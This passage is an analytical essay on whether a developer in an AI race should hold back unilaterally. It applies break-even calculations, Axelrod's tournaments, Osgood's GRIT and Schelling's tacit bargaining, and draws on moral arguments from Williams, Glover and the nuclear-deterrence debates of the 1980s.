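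Stopping is worth (1 − *q*) × *L*.

If *W* = 100, *L* = 40, *q* = 20 per cent and A has an even chance of winning, stopping is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 and joining is worth 70 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 54 per cent, and A does better to stop when *p* is higher. If B's safe victory is worth 80 instead of 40, stopping is worth 64 and joining is worth 90 × (1 − *p*), so A does better to stop when *p* exceeds about 29 per cent. The table gives this break-even value of *p* for other cases, with *q* still at 20 per cent.

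| Value of B's safe victory | A's chance of winning: 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 85% | 91% |
| 40 | 30% | 54% | 66% |
| 80 | 22% | 29% | 35% |

If A's entry adds no danger, *p* equals *q* and the two chances of survival cancel out. As in the earlier calculation for racing, joining is then better at any risk short of certain catastrophe, provided that A has some chance of winning and prefers its own victory to B's. So even if AI will very probably kill everyone, A has no selfish reason to stop alone unless a second racer makes the outcome noticeably worse.

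A's restraint would probably lower the risk of catastrophe, because two projects mean two chances of disaster if either side's system could cause one, and not just the winner's. If each project has an independent 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk is 20 per cent when A stops (*q*) and 36 per cent when both continue (*p*). With an even chance of winning, A should then stop if it values B's safe victory at more than two-thirds of its own. This calculation leaves out the pressure each side puts on the other to hurry, which would raise *p* further. Nobody has measured either effect, so whether A should stop depends on the numbers one assumes.

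Much also depends on *L*, since a side that counts its rival's victory as no better than extinction gains nothing by stopping. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives a more optimistic reason for a high *L*. It argues that if the winner keeps control of a technology that can make almost anything, most of today's political disputes would no longer matter, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need prison camps. That assumes rulers repress people only when they have to. Amodei fears that repression would become permanent if nobody could resist it. Neither writer has evidence from a comparable case.

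### Why the side behind might stop first

The break-even point falls with A's chance of winning. If A has no chance, any added danger is reason enough to stop. *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, an essay posted on internet forums, bases a strategy on this. A side that will lose anyway should prefer to lose to a rival that still controls its AI, so it should stop and make sure the leader can see it has stopped. The leader can then pause too without being overtaken, and make its own victory safer.

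The argument requires four things of the side that is behind:

- It cannot catch up at the two sides' present speeds.
- The leader will not slow down so much, out of its own caution, that the follower could overtake it.
- The follower would rather survive under the leader than see AI take over.
- Whoever first reaches some critical level of capability gains control of the world, so there is no consolation prize for coming second.

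For the leader to pause in return, it must be able to tell whether the follower resumes. It must also be sure that the follower could not overtake it if both resumed at the same time, and that no new method of building AI will appear during the pause and change who is ahead.

A follower with nothing to lose should stop even if the leader will probably not respond. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader will pause in response, and a pause would cut the risk of a takeover by 10 percentage points, stopping reduces the risk by 3 points on average. With more than two competitors, though, everyone behind the leader would have to stop.

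These conditions are very hard to meet. Second place in AI is currently valuable because it brings revenue, military uses and influence. The follower may also think the leader's victory would be as bad as a takeover, as the DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic to Hitler seems to. And few followers believe they have no chance of winning. The leader, meanwhile, would have to guess how long it could pause alone before the follower overtook it, which is about 12 months in the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). It would also have to use that time well, because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, a pause that teaches nothing can prolong people's exposure to existing systems.

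An author's note added to *Pause from Behind* in May 2026 mostly withdraws the argument. The note says that AI might advance too abruptly for the two sides to react to each other in this way, and that a short pause seems far from enough to solve the problem of controlling AI.

There is also some evidence that people who fall behind in a race take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race in pairs. In each round a player moved forward one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were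 ahead. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the effect was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it never affected the opponent. The experiment therefore left out the fear of a reckless leader that is supposed to make a follower stop.

### Handing the outcome to a less careful rival

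The usual reply to all these arguments is that a careful leader who stops lets someone more reckless win. Grace was already responding to this objection in 2023. The break-even formula does not account for it, because it assigns the race a single probability of catastrophe no matter who wins.

Suppose instead that, without the pressure of a race, A would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and B would have a 40 per cent chance. If A stops, the risk is 40 per cent. If A races with an even chance of winning, and the pressure adds 10 percentage points to each side's risk, the average risk is 35 per cent, so A's entry lowers the overall risk. With *L* at 80, the race would have to add more than about 23 points to each side's risk for stopping to be A's better choice. With *L* at 40, it would have to add more than about 47 points. The reply is therefore strong if A really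 is that much more careful than B.

Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect the remaining developers to be careless, which is the "unilateralist's curse". When several parties could each take a dangerous step and they disagree about how dangerous it is, the least worried one will take it. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When a developer stops because it is worried, the developers that remain are less worried on average.

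Rendall and colleagues doubt that a careful leader can stay careful while racing. Competition takes time and people away from safety research, makes joint research with the rival harder and tempts developers to loosen restraints on their systems. Aschenbrenner proposed using part of the lead to work on safety when the time came. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without intolerable losses. His plan also requires a government that wants such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

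A careful side can also make its rival safer without beating it. No state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence, so a side that finds out how to keep control has good reason to publish the method. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared methods cut B's risk in the example from 40 to 20 per cent, the pressure needed to make stopping worthwhile falls from about 23 points to 14 (with *L* at 80). A could share its methods and keep racing, but it would have less reason to race because a victory by B would be less dangerous. Sharing helps only if B adopts the methods and they still work on systems more powerful than the ones A studied before it stopped.

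These calculations all hold B's speed and carelessness fixed. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rival is substantially less likely to race against a side that has stopped. If B then slowed down even a little and took more care, *q* would fall and stopping would be worth more. With *L* at 40 and an even chance of winning, cutting *q* from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the break-even value of *p* from about 54 to 49 per cent.

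## The case for restraint as a first move

Even if an arms race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, one side can still expect to gain by holding back first. If side B can see that side A has slowed down, B can slow down too, so A gives up something now in the hope of shared restraint later. Advocates usually cite President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and the nuclear cuts of 1991, and Amodei's "race to the top" among AI companies relies on a similar hope.

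Most versions of this strategy allow A to race again if B never responds, so the argument depends on how likely B is to respond and whether it can do so in time.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to write computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes the contest. Axelrod received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 or 0 points per round. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to average out luck. Only total points counted, so a program gained nothing extra by outscoring a particular opponent.

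The winner was the shortest program, "tit for tat", submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won overall by scoring well with many different programs.

The entry JOSS shows how others lost points. It played like tit for tat, except that 10 per cent of the time it answered cooperation with a surprise defection. Tit for tat then retaliated, JOSS retaliated in turn, and the two took turns defecting until another surprise defection left both defecting for the rest of the match. Axelrod concluded that even expert strategists had been too competitive and too slow to forgive, and had underestimated how readily the other side would respond.

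Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who entered a second tournament. It drew 62 entrants, according to *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and tit for tat won again. The final code for that tournament is lost, but Gaffney and Glynatsi (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recreated it from the entrants' surviving programs.

Tit for tat is not the best strategy in every setting. Axelrod found that a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The tournaments also left out noise, meaning moves that a player makes or reads wrongly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A further mistake can leave both defecting. Over a long match with occasional mistakes, they average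 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose each move by coin toss. Programs that let some defections pass do better in noisy games.

In AI, a developer that has paused might release a model it had trained earlier, and its rival might mistake the release for a breach. A side that restrains first would therefore need to be slower to retaliate than tit for tat, but this would also make it easier for its rival to cheat.

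### How much the future must count

Suppose both sides are showing restraint, and B will race forever if A races even once. Let *d* be the weight A gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. This weight reflects A's impatience and the chance that there will be a next round.

Restraining throughout is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which is 3/(1 − *d*).

Racing from now on is worth 5 + *d* + *d*² + …, which is 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

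Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If A races, it gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, so restraint is at least as good only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before it.

Tit for tat is a milder threat because A could race once, receive a payoff of 0 in the next round while B retaliates, and then return to shared restraint. A gains nothing from this only if 3 + 3*d* is at least 5, so *d* must be at least two-thirds.

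People respond to the chance of future rounds roughly as this reasoning suggests. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots that they knew would retaliate permanently against defection. People cooperated more in the first round when another round was more likely, and they cooperated more than theory predicted. Some later defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon.

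If A and B are already racing, A also has to decide whether to move first. A loses 1 point by restraining alone for one round. If B responds with restraint and both sides continue to restrain, A gains 2 points in every later round, worth 18 points in total when *d* is 0.9. A trial round is therefore worthwhile if B is more than about 6 per cent likely to respond this way, assuming A can return to the mutual race no worse off than before.

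### When the race can end for good

The most serious objection in the case of AI is that one side might win permanently before the other can retaliate. A threat to race in all later rounds is a weak deterrent if there may be no later rounds. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) called AI "the ultimate arms race" because whoever builds it first can take over the world.

Let *h* be the chance in each round that the race ends for good, whatever the two sides do. The weight of the next round then falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *h*). If *d* is 0.9 and *h* exceeds about 44 per cent, this weight is below 0.5, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain cooperation. Under tit for tat, the limit on *h* is about 26 per cent. The table assumes permanent retaliation, and its last column shows how likely the other side must be to reciprocate for a first move to be justified.

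| Chance per round that the race ends | Weight of next round | Restrain throughout | Race from now on | Chance of an answer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 19% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.8 | Restraint would not last |

The assumption that the race ends regardless of what anyone does favours restraint, because in practice a side might win by cheating. Suppose that racing for one round, before B reacts, gives A a chance *g* of permanent victory, worth 100 points. With *d* at 0.9 and no other risk of the race ending, racing is worth 14 + 81*g*, compared with 30 for lasting restraint. A does better to cheat if *g* is above about 20 per cent. If victory is worth 1,000 points, a chance of 2 per cent is enough. People who expect AI to give its first owner control of the world should therefore expect cooperation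 to be fragile, even between sides that value the future highly.

Faster detection makes cooperation easier to sustain. A round lasts as long as B takes to notice a change and react to it. If the race has a 60 per cent chance of ending within a year and B reacts only once a year, the weight of the next round is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is below the threshold of 0.5. If B reacts every month, the weight from one month to the next is about 0.92. The payoffs for each round shrink in proportion, so the threshold stays the same and cooperation can hold. Cooperation is also easier to sustain if one round of cheating gains a smaller advantage.

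*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that states will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, and that they should cooperate early. Not knowing which round is the last helps, because neither side can plan to cheat in that round and reason backwards to cheating in earlier ones, as Abraham and colleagues feared. But *h* will probably rise as systems improve. If both sides can foresee when it will pass the threshold, they will expect cooperation to end then, and the same backward reasoning will apply from that date. Early restraint would have to produce something lasting before then, such as inspections that both sides trust.

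### Osgood's graduated steps

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked on how two sides could begin cooperating when neither trusted the other. He noticed that the United States and the Soviet Union answered each other's hostile moves quickly, and he thought they might answer peaceful ones too. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that his working definition of a unilateral initiative was a peaceful act that the other side could use as a model for its own. One of his examples was withdrawing from some foreign bases.

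His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* developed this into a strategy called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives ten rules for it, which amount to the following procedure:

1. A keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to meet an attack.
2. A publicly announces a small step in advance, presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites B to respond.
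3. A takes the step on schedule, whether or not B has promised anything, and in a form that B can check.
4. If B responds, A takes a larger step. If B does not, A keeps taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time.
5. A varies the field and the place, so that it does not weaken itself too much in any one of them.

Osgood wanted A to leave the form of the response open, because an exact request would sound like a demand with a threat behind it. He thought reciprocating voluntarily would do more than anything else to make B conciliatory. He also warned against opening with a large, sudden concession, which B might read as weakness. And he warned against mixing promises with threats, since each makes the other less believable.

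GRIT is more persistent than tit for tat, which stops cooperating after a single defection. A can tolerate the risk of persisting because each step is small. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that A should be able to reverse the steps without major harm to its security. Osgood became more cautious over time. The 1962 rules quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) are mostly about variety, sincerity and persistence. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood's later rules put much more emphasis on protecting A if B defects.

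Laboratory evidence supports the idea. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors and had each play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds, used one of three strategies (GRIT, tit for tat or constant cooperation) in the next ten, and always cooperated in the last ten. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT, although the competitors thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. This may be because GRIT calls for A to explain what it is doing, while tit for tat and constant cooperation do not.

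Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments and studies of relations between states. He found that general reciprocity usually works when a side adds unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. That is encouraging for restraint as a first move, but an AI race might let one side take permanent control, which no player could do in Lindskold and colleagues' experiment.

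An AI developer could imitate GRIT by delaying a release, or by announcing a limit on the size of its next training run and letting outsiders check it. Osgood's first rule is harder to follow. A nuclear deterrent still protected its owner after a small concession, but a developer's main protection is its lead, and slowing down reduces that lead. Bidgood also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that GRIT does not ensure that a partner who was reliable in small matters will stay reliable as the stakes rise. In AI, the stakes rise even if neither side makes another concession, because the systems become more capable.

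### Limits that both sides can recognise

Rivals can sometimes settle on a limit without negotiating, by watching what each other does. The economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining. It requires a limit that both sides will recognise. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling compares "no gas" with "some gas". "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and enemies who cannot talk are unlikely to guess the same answers. "No gas" is simple enough for both to arrive at separately. So is a rule against nuclear weapons, and in a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) noted that nobody had used them since Nagasaki.

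A visible stop is easier for a rival to match than a modest slowdown. If A develops AI at two-thirds of its possible speed, B can hardly tell what A is doing or what would count as matching it. A rule such as "no training runs above this size" is easier to copy, though B must still be able to see whether A keeps it. But the clearest limits usually require A to give up the most, whereas Osgood wanted the first steps to be small. His advice to accept any friendly response also works better for reducing hostility than for limiting a technology. If B answers an AI pause with a trade concession, relations may improve while B's AI keeps advancing.

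### Reassuring a rival about a decisive advantage

B may keep racing because it fears what A would do after winning. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could ease that fear. They use "restraint" differently, to mean a policy of not using powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, even if the United States easily could. They mainly want to prevent a frightened rival from starting a war, but they note that the same fear might push other governments to develop AI recklessly.

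Such a promise is hard to believe because the United States would have to keep it after becoming far more powerful. A penalty that looks severe today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once domination was possible.

Making a sacrifice in advance to show good faith does not solve this. A sacrifice is convincing only if an insincere state would not make it. But a state that planned to dominate others would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it had the means, so it would make the sacrifice too. Patell and Guest conclude that a state must face a penalty for breaking its promise, and that the penalty must exceed everything the state could gain by doing so. If domination is worth 50 and the penalty is 10, an aggressive government will make the promise and break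 it later. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, since American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States could still use the chips remotely. They think it is very unlikely to accept this now, and an aggressive government might take the chips back by force. More ordinary measures include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. All these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it.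 But Patell and Guest think real governments are much less certain, so a combination of modest measures might be enough to reassure them.

Slowing development could signal peaceful intentions better than an ordinary sacrifice would, because it delays the advantage an aggressive state wants. A state with no such ambition gives up less by slowing. But a country with a comfortable lead can slow a little and still expect to win, and its rival knows this. To prove its intentions, the leading country would have to slow enough to put its lead at risk.

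### Restraint because the rival reasons alike

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues for cooperating even when the players choose only once and cannot see each other's choice. He wrote to twenty friends and offered them money based on the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each had to decide alone whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their game with each of the nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would get 57 dollars, and if everyone defected, each would get 19. Of the first seven whose answers he describes, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Axelrod defected because he saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once.

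Hofstadter thought nearly all of them had missed a step in the reasoning. He argued that if reason alone settles the question, equally rational people in the same position must reach the same answer, just as two pupils who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect. Since everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, a rational player should cooperate. He called such players "superrational".

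The argument can hold even if A and B do not always reason alike. Let *r* be the chance that B reasons as A does and makes the same choice, and suppose that otherwise B makes the opposite choice. Restraint then brings A an average of 3*r*, and racing brings *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Restraint is better when *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If B instead races whenever it does not reason as A does, racing always brings A 1, and the threshold falls to one-third.

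Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it causes, reject this reasoning. A's choice does not cause B's, so A should treat B's choice as fixed, and racing then gives A a better result whatever B chooses. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate and defected on these grounds. Demski describes superrationality as reasoning as if one controlled the other player's policy. A causal decision theorist would say that A has no such control. Hofstadter replies that one choice can be evidence of another without influencing it. Two similar counties may repeatedly vote alike, so the result in one helps to predict the result in the other. His critics can accept this and still say that a voter in the first county has no power over the second.

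Even if one accepts Hofstadter's argument, two governments may be too different for it to apply. Hofstadter thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were nearly interchangeable and that neither saw it. In AI, the United States leads and China follows, so they have different things to lose by stopping, and they also have different information and ways of making decisions. American and Chinese advocates of racing do reason alike, as Amodei and Liu show, but that makes it more likely that both sides will race. For restraint to be the better choice, A must think it likely that B's leaders would also accept Hofstadter's argument and act on it. Even Hofstadter's friends, who all had the same letter and the same payoffs, gave different answers.

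## The case that restraint is owed even at a loss

If one side stops racing, its rival may carry on at the same speed, the danger may be as great as before, and the side that stopped may end up poorer, weaker or under the rival's power. Some philosophers think that side could still have a duty to stop, just as a person has a duty not to join a robbery that will go ahead anyway. They developed this argument mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, when writing about weapons research and nuclear deterrence.

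### "If I don't, someone else will"

The standard example comes from *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

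Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results for everyone, George should take the job, because his family would gain and the research would go more slowly with him than with the other man. Williams doubts that this could be the right answer. He objects that the theory leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, as opposed to what other people do, and he connects this responsibility with integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he tries in much of his work to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

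Williams distrusts utilitarian arguments that George should refuse the job because of remote effects, such as his later misery or the example he would set. If taking the job does the most good, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little. He is also too obscure to set an example.

Jonathan Glover, who thinks people should judge acts by their results, examined the same excuse two years later in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The paper (cited here in Polish translation as Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) begins with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist wishes his country would not do such research but says, correctly, that someone else would take his place. Glover notes that a contract killer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, yet Glover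 thinks anyone who looks only at results will find it very hard to refute.

Glover distinguishes acts that make almost no difference from acts that make none. To show that the first kind can still be wrong, he imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. A developer that speeds up a crowded AI race only slightly is likewise responsible for its share of the added danger.

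The claim that an act makes no difference at all is harder to answer. Glover first looks for side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something more useful, influence colleagues, and criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal may also lead to others, as when falling confidence in a currency makes more people sell it. But an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer may have none of these reasons to refuse. Glover thinks such a scientist would be permitted to take the job, and that it might be better not to advertise this conclusion.

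### Responsibility for one's own acts

Someone who shares Williams's view can say that A is responsible only for what A builds, so if B builds a system that escapes control, B is responsible for the disaster. Glover calls this outlook the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people often suffer because one person refuses to take part in a wrong.

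Williams's second example shows how much can be lost through restraint. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams claims only that it is not obvious Jim should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover thinks a man who could not bring himself to shoot would have an admirable trait that influenced him too strongly.

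Which example an AI race resembles depends on how A's entry changes the danger. If joining would make a catastrophe less likely, as people who want a careful leader believe, A's position is like Jim's, and A lets others die by refusing. If joining would make a catastrophe more likely, both the results and A's responsibility count against racing. Responsibility matters most when A's entry would leave the danger unchanged, because refusing then leaves the rest of the world no worse off and A gives up only its own gains.

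Glover's more basic doubt is whether causing harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm. Most people believe it is, and the distinction will matter to a state that has to choose between building a dangerous system and letting a rival build one. But a philosopher who rejects the distinction will see little point in the state refusing merely so that its rival is to blame.

### Risks to people who never agreed

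Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have no part in the race. The philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, made a similar objection to nuclear deterrence. By his count, the five countries that practised it contained about a third of the world's people. The other two-thirds lived with the danger of nuclear winter, the global cold that smoke from burning cities might cause, though they had threatened nobody. In *Nuclear intentions*, Dworkin adds that even someone who holds all citizens responsible for their government's aggression must count people in other countries as noncombatants.

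Imposing a risk on strangers can be acceptable. Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that a risk is fair when people impose it on one another, as drivers do. Non-nuclear countries could not return the risk that the nuclear powers imposed on them, and the nuclear powers were trying to keep it that way. The AI race is just as one-sided, because a few companies in two countries create a danger for everyone else.

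Lackey also compared the risk of nuclear deterrence with the risk of driving. If American drivers kill 20,000 people a year and a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Lackey asked whether anyone believed deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. The same arithmetic gives a strict standard for AI. A system with a 1 in 400,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive would cause 20,000 expected deaths a year, which equals Lackey's figure for driving. If a developer puts the chance at 1 per cent a year, its estimate is 4,000 times as high.

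Advocates of racing can reply that outsiders face B's risk whether or not A joins, and would want A to race if A were the safer developer. That may be true, but nobody has asked them. Lackey also rejected a similar argument, that the United States deserved credit for making the world safer by not starting a preventive war. He compared this to a driver claiming to improve road safety by not driving drunk. The analogy is weaker for AI, because a safer developer that stays out of the race could make room for a more dangerous one, which does not happen when a sober driver stays at home.

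### If everyone reasoned this way

A common reply to "someone else will" is to ask what would happen if everyone said that, and many AI developers do say it. Remmelt (2026), in *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?*, sets out a company's reasoning in eight premises. They largely match the case for racing, but one is that rivals learn from the leader and so catch up faster. A company that considers itself one of the "good guys" may decide to stay ahead. If every company does this, each treats the others as reckless and helps them speed up.

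Glover doubts that asking "What if everyone did that?" settles anything, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If everyone built dangerous AI, the result would be terrible. But A proposes to build it only when someone else would do so anyway. The philosopher David Lyons argued that when the act is fully described, the question gives the same answer as asking what A's own act would change. Other philosophers avoid this by limiting how much of other people's behaviour the description may include. Glover replies that the question can then lead to disaster, because a state in a nuclear standoff might conclude that it should disarm, and its enemies might destroy it if it disarmed alone.

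Still, asking the question shows how the excuse that the other side will race anyway can be self-fulfilling. As in a stag hunt, two sides can both end up racing only because each expects the other to. Hofstadter's superrationality makes the further claim that similar reasoners will choose alike, which the moral question does not assume.

Another argument appeals to fairness. Glover thinks unfairness matters when someone stops helping to push a car, which makes the work harder for the others, but not when someone doesn't vote, which makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) objects that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. Both views would condemn a company that raced ahead while its competitors held back at their own expense, but they give a company little reason to stop while all its competitors are racing.

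### Lackey's case for one-sided disarmament

Philosophers tested these ideas most thoroughly in a dispute over whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. Lackey started it in 1982 with "Missiles and Morals", which judged deterrence by its consequences. He estimated that a war between two nuclear powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence would therefore save more lives only if it made war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe it did.

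For example, with a 2 per cent chance of war under deterrence, disarmament leads to more deaths on average only if the chance of an attack on the disarmed country is above 30 per cent. Lackey also considered other ways of deciding. Knowt's *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'* lists four, including minimax (choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad) and disaster avoidance (minimising the chance of any disaster).

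Gregory Kavka, in "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament", and Russell Hardin both replied in the same journal in 1983. Kavka had already argued that deterrence carried a smaller risk of a greater disaster (nuclear war), while disarmament carried a greater risk of a lesser one (Soviet domination). If nobody can estimate the odds reliably, he thought, comparing average harm is not a plausible way to choose, and deterrence is permissible. Hardin's reply compared unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament, which the fifteen-to-one comparison leaves out. A state that keeps its weapons can still offer to trade them away.

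In *Disarmament Revisited*, Lackey (1983) answered both critics. Two years later, he still maintained that deterrence failed the utilitarian test. He considered lives saved and lost most important, and said his original paper had also dealt with nuclear blackmail and other effects.

Whether disarmament does less harm on average than deterrence depends on how bad domination is. If a one-sided nuclear attack has a harm of 1 and a full war has a harm of 15, deterrence with a 2 per cent chance of war has an average harm of 0.30. If disarmament carries a 5 per cent chance of attack and adds 40 percentage points to the chance of domination, its average harm is 0.05 plus 0.4 times the harm of domination. Disarmament is then better only if domination is less than about 63 per cent as bad as a one-sided attack. If deterrence carries only a 0.2 per cent chance of war, its average harm is 0.03, so it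 is better than disarmament even if domination does no harm.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argued that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination for Americans, for Soviet citizens, for people in neutral countries and above all for future generations, who might never exist. A policy that makes war less likely is therefore better even if it makes domination more likely, provided that the risk of domination does not rise by much more than the risk of war falls and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. McMahan acknowledged that if deterrence carried only a tiny risk of war, disarming could reduce that risk very little while greatly increasing the risk of domination. He also concluded only that disarmament was better than existing policy, so a much smaller arsenal might have been better still.

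McMahan argued that people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule would still be free to choose death under it, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live.

### Renouncing deterrence even if the Soviet Union won

In 1987 three Catholic philosophers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, also called for one-sided disarmament, but without comparing harms. Ruston (1988), in a review of *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, summarises their argument, which has five steps:

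1. The United States, Britain and France base their security on threats to destroy cities.
2. These threats are not a bluff. A leader might secretly intend never to fire, but the crews of missile submarines have to be ready to.
3. It is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, even if the intention depends on an attack that may never come.
4. Good results cannot justify the intention, because weighing up future consequences cannot show what is right.
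5. States must therefore give up the deterrent at once, and citizens must stop cooperating with it.

The fifth step rules out keeping the weapons until the other side agrees to disarm. Many bishops accepted that compromise, but Grisez (1982) had already argued against it in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that if the West disarmed, the Soviet Union would use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions, leaving Western countries at best like Finland and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, they wrote, "We have not held that it is better to be Red than dead." They held only that the nuclear threat was forbidden, whatever the consequences of giving it up.

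Some critics found these predictions too pessimistic, and others found them too optimistic. Bishop (1988), in *The Crime of Deterrence*, called the assumptions about Soviet aims bizarre, and the New York Review's critic thought the Soviet system might well collapse. Its collapse in 1991 shows that a feared rival may not last as long as people expect, though it does not prove that disarmament would have been safe, since the West still had its weapons. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* argued that the results could be worse than the three philosophers admitted. Without an American deterrent, the Soviet Union might attack China with nuclear weapons, and more countries would build their own. The reviewer suspected the philosophers would answer "So what?", since they gave such results no weight.

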